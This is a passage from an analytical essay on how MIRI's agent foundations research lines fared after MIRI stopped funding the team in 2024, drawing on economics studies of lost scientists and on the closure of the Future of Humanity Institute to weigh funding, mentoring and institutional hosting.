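| World-models and concepts | Garrabrant, Eisenstat | Wentworth, Lorell | Also Kirchner and several others | Factored space models, condensation, natural latents | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, then Resolution | Yes, by both groups |
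| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy | Appel | Appel, Pathak | Regret bounds, ambiguous online learning, faster bandit algorithms | Probably ARIA | Yes, by Kosoy's own group |
| Corrigibility | Nobody clearly at MIRI; Thornley at Oxford | Thornley, Goldstein, Robinson | Also Nayebi, Thorstad, Cullen, Garland and others | Impossibility theorems, training experiments | Mostly universities | Yes, mainly by outsiders |

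A line counts as taken up if at least one paid researcher outside MIRI has published new work on it since June 2024. All five lines pass, which makes the test less useful than it looks. The trust line passes largely because Demski found some funding and continued the work.

If MIRI's former staff and associates all stopped publishing, research on decision theory and corrigibility would continue much as it is. Work on concepts would lose Garrabrant and Eisenstat, but Wentworth and Lorell would continue it. The learning-theoretic agenda would nearly disappear, since Kosoy wrote or co-wrote all of its main recent theory papers, and research on trust would shrink to an occasional post.

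### Why some lines found new people

A good theorem that other people can use does not guarantee that a line of research will survive. The best example is logical induction, which is probably the most substantial result the team produced but belongs to the line with the weakest outside support. Appel and Kosoy borrowed its prediction market, but they used it to bound a learner's regret, not to study trust. Work on corrigibility spread with much weaker mathematics. "Corrigibility" (2015) mainly showed that several proposals fail, and Thornley took up the problem it posed without adopting a solution from it.

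The table fits better with the idea that a line of research needs an academic discipline that is ready for its question. Game theorists already studied programs that read each other's code, decision theorists already argued about whether preferences must be complete, and learning theorists already proved regret bounds, so they could all judge a new result without first accepting MIRI's view of AI. Hardly anyone outside had a comparable reason to ask when an agent should approve its own successor. Research on concepts is an intermediate case. Two academics helped write the factored spaces paper for causality researchers, but most of the people explaining condensation are already interested in alignment.

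Academics also tend to work only on the parts of a problem that they can publish. Conitzer's group has set aside the question of what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned a different output, and Thornley's conditions don't cover obedient helpers. A line of research can therefore seem to be doing well even though no more people are working on its hardest question than before.

Separate funding clearly helped Kosoy, who already had other donors when MIRI's money ended. But Kosoy also had a receptive discipline, and the two tend to come together because universities pay people to work on questions that their disciplines recognize. Separate funding doesn't easily explain Eisenstat's case, because he was on MIRI's payroll in June 2024 and had no research group of his own, yet his theory of concepts did well. MIRI kept him, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended money for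 his program.

Open publication can't explain the differences among the five lines of research, since researchers had published the basic questions of all five before MIRI ended the team. Outsiders may still need open publication to continue a line of research. No outsider appears to have continued MIRI's private engineering program, which would be a sixth case. But MIRI's leaders had concluded that the program had largely failed, so outsiders might not have continued it even if MIRI had published everything.

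Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and at most five of those appear here. The cases also aren't independent, since Demski has worked on at least three of the lines of research. A receptive discipline is also much easier to recognize afterward. In 2017 academic philosophy might have looked receptive to functional decision theory, but a journal later rejected the paper.

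The comparison suggests that a strong theorem isn't enough to sustain a line of research. It can't show that a receptive discipline is enough, or even necessary. Trust is the only line that clearly lacks such a discipline, and it may be the hardest of the five subjects.

### How one employer's decision spreads

The most direct effect was on salaries. Most of the team stayed in the field, so the research has so far lost more time than people. Demski, for example, had to spend time looking for grants. Short grants can also influence what people study, because someone with money for one year has good reason to avoid a question that may take five.

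MIRI's researchers also knew things they had never written down. A newcomer can read the proof that logical inductors exist, but can't read about the definitions that Garrabrant and his coauthors tried first and abandoned. Eisenstat had a tiling result he never published. Resolution calls the judgment about which theorems to prove "tacit knowledge", and argues that people now acquire it only through long experience and intensive mentoring. When a group of five breaks up, there may be nobody left to explain why a promising idea failed in 2016.

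Demski believed that secrecy slowed the research, and he also found it hard to see how secret results would ever do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. He still thought that people should keep some work private, roughly dangerous research on AI capabilities. By August 2024 he had begun to open some of his research video calls to the public so that outsiders could hear arguments that might never appear in a paper.

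Demski knew MIRI from the inside, but he had no comparison group, and he was seeking donors, who would need written work to read. Secrecy also can't explain everything about a team that was allowed to publish. His argument is more convincing about what happens after a group breaks up, because a result that only a few colleagues have seen is easily lost when they leave.

Losing the organization also affects training, but more slowly. MIRI had introduced people to the subject through workshops and MIRIx groups, and its researchers were the obvious mentors. AFFINE thanks 19 mentors for their work at its 2026 seminar. Of these, only Demski had been on MIRI's final list of agent foundations staff, and Kosoy had been a research associate. AFFINE evidently found other people to teach alignment theory, but most of them could not pass on ten years of experience with MIRI's particular questions. This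 kind of loss takes a long time to show up in counts of researchers, because they leave out people who never entered the field.

Finally, other funders may treat an employer's pessimism as settling whether research is worth funding. On one forum, a commenter argued that MIRI had plenty of money and had still decided that safety research wasn't worth funding, so its leaders' experience should count in any discussion of less popular approaches. The commenter also claimed that MIRI had stopped funding all safety research, which wasn't true. Another participant agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the work MIRI had paid for, but refused to apply their judgment to other research, such as work on natural abstractions and incomplete preferences.

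This exchange shows how a judgment about one team can become a judgment about a field as people repeat it. It doesn't show that any donor withheld money for this reason. At least some of the researchers still received grants, and even the Survival and Flourishing Fund track on which Bourgon and Soares served recommended money for Eisenstat's program. MIRI's pessimism probably mattered more to donors who couldn't judge the work independently, and those donors are also the least likely to explain publicly why they gave nothing.

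### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Economists have measured some of these effects in larger fields. They look for cases where a field lost its leaders for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the loss caused the field's decline or resulted from it.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) measures how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their coauthors' output. The scientists died at an average age of 57 and had worked with an average of 47 coauthors. The study covers 5,267 scientist-coauthor pairs and compares the coauthors with similar people whose own eminent collaborators had not died. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

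The fall was steeper for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, but not for coauthors of scientists with good connections to the main government funder, the National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a source of grants and introductions.

MIRI's researchers, such as Garrabrant and Demski, lost their employer but could still exchange ideas with each other and with everyone else. So the estimate of 5 to 8 percent applies to the loss of a colleague's ideas, which MIRI's decision mostly didn't cause. It would be more relevant to a case like Benson-Tilsen's, if he stopped working on these questions and his former colleagues could no longer draw on his ideas.

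*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a subfield after a leading scientist dies. It compares 3,076 subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more.

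The increase in other researchers' papers outweighed the decline in collaborators' papers because collaborators had written only about 11 of every 100. Collaborators' output fell to about 9 papers while the others' rose from 89 to about 97, for a total of roughly 105. Most of the newcomers had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They produced about 38 percent more papers in the most heavily cited 1 percent, and they relied more on recent ideas from elsewhere.

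This looks encouraging for agent foundations, but the arithmetic depends on having many outsiders. If insiders had written 90 of every 100 papers, which is closer to the situation in research on trust, the same percentage changes would leave about 71 papers by insiders and 11 by outsiders, a total fall of 18 percent. Medicine also has many possible newcomers, with more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools and academic medical centers in 2015. When one of them changes subject, the university usually keeps paying the same salary. A computer scientist who wanted to take up tiling agents would first have to find funding.

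Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small research teams, such as pure mathematics. They suggest such fields may adjust more smoothly, because people who work alone depend less on anyone's laboratory or approval. That could be true of decision theory, where a philosopher needs little more than a salary and time. The study also can't explain why corrigibility research grew, since Thornley had started work on it before MIRI withdrew.

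In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, outsiders' output rose by about 22 percent where the existing papers were loosely related but by only about 7 percent where they were closely related, though the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that outsiders hesitate to enter a subject whose researchers share a narrow set of ideas and methods. Much of MIRI's work would look like such a subject to a newcomer.

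### Dismissed mathematicians and their students

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. MIRI's decision was nothing like this persecution, but the dismissals of mathematicians let economists measure how a sudden loss of experts affects the people who remain.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) studies everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. In 1933 and 1934 the universities lost 41 mathematics professors, about 18 percent of the total. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some other departments lost none, so the paper compares students whose department suddenly got worse with students whose department did not. It measures a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors.

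An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of their teachers made mathematics students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 citations over a career, compared with an average of about 11 per student. So the quality of their teachers affected these mathematicians for decades, even though a student in 1930 could already read the important papers.

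This is the closest parallel to training in agent foundations, since the subject is mathematical and the students needed little equipment. But most of the dismissed professors left Germany and could hardly supervise anyone there, whereas Demski was teaching at AI Safety Camp within a year of leaving MIRI and could meet students by video. MIRI also never had doctoral students as Göttingen did. Waldinger's results support the claim that good mentors are hard to replace with reading, but his percentages don't apply to MIRI.

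In the month the law passed, British academics founded an organization to help the professors. Many well-known mathematicians found positions abroad without help, but older and less famous ones had more trouble. Similarly, it was easier to find an organization to support agent foundations research that other people already recognized, whatever its other merits.

Other studies of the dismissals had mixed results. *Peer effects in science* (2011), a study of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany, reports no evidence that losing colleagues at their own university made them less productive, even when the colleagues were excellent. But Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations and that the effect lasted. Losing 10 percent of the buildings and equipment to bombs reduced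 output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

These findings are compatible if the universities lost the work of the people who left and could not find equally good replacements, while those who stayed carried on as before. They also fit the result that scientists suffer most from losing someone who works on the same ideas, and that person may well be in another city. For agent foundations, this suggests that breaking up a team does much less harm than driving its members out of the subject.

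*Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* reports that most scientific collaborations are short. It also finds that people who worked with the same eminent scientist tend not to work with each other in the next period, whether or not that scientist died suddenly. By comparison, it is unusual that three of MIRI's five researchers regrouped at Resolution.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

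On April 16, 2024, two months before MIRI announced its decision, the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, whose interests overlapped with MIRI's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

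In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg described its last years as a "gradual suffocation", according to Daily Nous's *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, he also suggested that the institute should have put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. These accounts come mostly from the institute's side and don't explain why the faculty acted as it did.

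The cases are most alike in that the host organization mattered even where outside money might have been available. Oxford did not let the institute raise funds, and MIRI chose not to administer grants for its former team as a group. Researchers with willing donors can still be unable to continue if nobody will employ them or receive the money. A university is therefore not automatically a safer host than a small nonprofit, although it has far more money and has existed for much longer.

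In other respects the cases differ. MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the research, whereas the institute reported administrative trouble. More than three years passed between the institute's hiring freeze and its closure, while MIRI publicly announced its team's departure about two weeks in advance. Some people at Oxford used that time, and The Decoder notes that spin-offs such as the Centre for the Governance of AI became independent organizations. MIRI's team had no such organization to join in June 2024.

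### Whether the decline was deserved

It is also possible that agent foundations lost support because it wasn't working. Soares and Yudkowsky's judgment is good evidence for this view because they had set up the team, understood the research better than almost any outside donor, and had to give up a plan they had once defended.

The results give them some support, since the central gaps in functional decision theory and in the work on self-trust are still open. An academic department with this record after a decade could expect hard questions from its funders, and MIRI's donors were entitled to ask the same ones.

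Critics can also point out that AI companies build neural networks, while most of these theorems are about idealized agents. Resolution's founders, who are sympathetic to theory, write that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. A MIRI employee has argued that a powerful enough system would be very hard to make safe whatever its design, and that neural networks make this worse because nobody fully understands them. That is a reason to worry about neural networks, but it doesn't show that a theorem about an agent that knows its own decision rule will help with them.

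The study of 452 scientists gives another reason to think MIRI's withdrawal could have been healthy. Subfields gained the most from outsiders when the leading scientist's work had been losing momentum before their death. However, the newcomers didn't publish more in total, because they gave up work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also note that a dominant group may be useful when a field is young, because its members share assumptions and can build on each other's results. This may apply to agent foundations, which is young by almost any standard.

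Relevance to neural networks doesn't explain very convincingly which lines of research did well, though. It fits corrigibility, where researchers have trained language models with Thornley's reward, but not program games or Kosoy's bandit problems, which are about as far from current AI systems as anything MIRI's team did. Outsiders continued these lines because their disciplines valued the questions.

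Low productivity is harder to assess. Research on trust has produced the least since 2024, but for much of that time it had one main researcher, who was also looking for money. Under those conditions it would have produced little whether it was promising or hopeless. Resolution now provides a better test. If several of the same people have steady salaries, publish openly and use much stronger AI systems, but still can't prove a realistic theorem about trust in five years, it will be much harder to blame MIRI for the lack of results.

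The pessimists have a good case that agent foundations has so far been of little practical use. Their claim that this drove people out of the field is weaker, partly because few left. MIRI's decision mainly changed who paid the researchers and how secure their positions were.

### Whether AI can replace lost expertise

If AI systems can do the mathematics, losing an experienced researcher may matter less. Resolution cites the recent disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures about distances between points as a dramatic example of what the best models can do. Kosoy and Pathak got a better bound from GPT-6 Astra after giving it their notes, and AFFINE's organizers found Anthropic's Fable much better at technical mathematics than Opus 4.8.

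AI systems make one kind of expertise easier to replace, the ability to prove a statement once somebody has written it down. Much of the work in the learning-theoretic agenda consists of such proofs. If Kosoy left, a capable learning theorist with an AI system could probably keep improving her bounds, because the definitions are public and everyone agrees on what a better bound is. It is much less clear that the same person could develop her theory of compositional learning, which doesn't yet have a precise statement.

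Research on trust is in a worse position. Its main difficulty is finding assumptions weak enough to be realistic and strong enough to prove something. An AI system can quickly prove a theorem from bad assumptions, but somebody still has to notice that they are bad. If AFFINE's organizers are right that people struggle to judge work they couldn't have done themselves, losing experienced researchers does more harm as AI improves, because there will be more results to judge and fewer people able to judge them.

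Resolution hopes to reduce this problem by collecting examples of experts' judgment and using them to improve AI models' judgment. That would preserve some of the knowledge that is now lost when people leave. Nobody has shown that this works for this kind of research, and Resolution says it isn't confident that its automation will succeed in time. It compares most of the work it envisions to ordinary programming with AI, in which people and models gradually build something large together. In the recent successes on Erdős problems, by contrast, people developed an automatic method and then applied it to a long list of well-defined questions.

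Relying on AI also makes researchers dependent on the few companies that own the best models, and those companies may not share the newest ones with everybody. In 2014, an independent theorist needed little besides a salary. In a few years, theorists without access to the latest models may be unable to keep up with those who have it.

### Resolution as a new center

Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat are on Resolution's team, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. The research on trust and concepts therefore again depends on the decisions of one employer and, indirectly, one grantmaker.

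Resolution has a serious argument for putting so many people in one place. Results in one area can be useless without results in another. For example, game theorists might prove that a debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge has a safe equilibrium. That proof doesn't help if training never reaches the equilibrium, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. Agent foundations researchers had few colleagues at MIRI who could answer such questions about neural networks, and they will have many at Resolution.

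*Peer effects in science* found no benefit in Germany from having excellent colleagues at the same university. This is a reason for some caution about the belief of Resolution's founders that science advances fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. The study isn't a direct test of that belief, because professors in one department often work on unrelated topics, and nobody had brought these professors together to solve a common problem. Still, the founders support their claim mainly with their own experience of working together across two organizations, and frequent calls and visits might also provide much of what they hope to gain. Their practical arguments for size, about security and fundraising, don't depend on whether sharing a building speeds up research.

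Resolution plans to give its research directors freedom that would protect agent foundations from a manager who wants everyone to follow the same approach. The founders say they want to resist pressure to conform, which they believe has left AI companies with too few different ideas about safety.

But all the directors report to Irving, and the founders' plan doesn't promise any of them a separate budget. A director who can choose every project still needs money to continue. MIRI's researchers also had considerable freedom in what they studied until MIRI stopped paying them. A fixed budget for several years, or an agreed period of notice, would protect the team better than freedom over its research agenda. Neither Resolution nor Gillen has announced any such protection.

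Resolution's strategy also creates a risk that agent foundations will lose funding. Its founders are making many bets and may have little time, so they should be willing to move money from slow projects to faster ones, as Soares was in 2020. Agent foundations is likely to be among the slower projects there too. Unlike MIRI's leaders, though, the founders never expected one theory to solve the whole problem, so they may be less disappointed if this one advances gradually.

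Resolution's founders acknowledge some of the danger to other groups. They write that their hiring may worsen the existing shortage of experienced researchers, and they say they will encourage donors to support smaller groups. How they use their own regranting budget will matter a great deal to agent foundations. Kosoy's group, Altair's group and AFFINE are still separate from Resolution, and each is small enough that a modest grant could keep it going if Resolution ever changed its mind about agent foundations.
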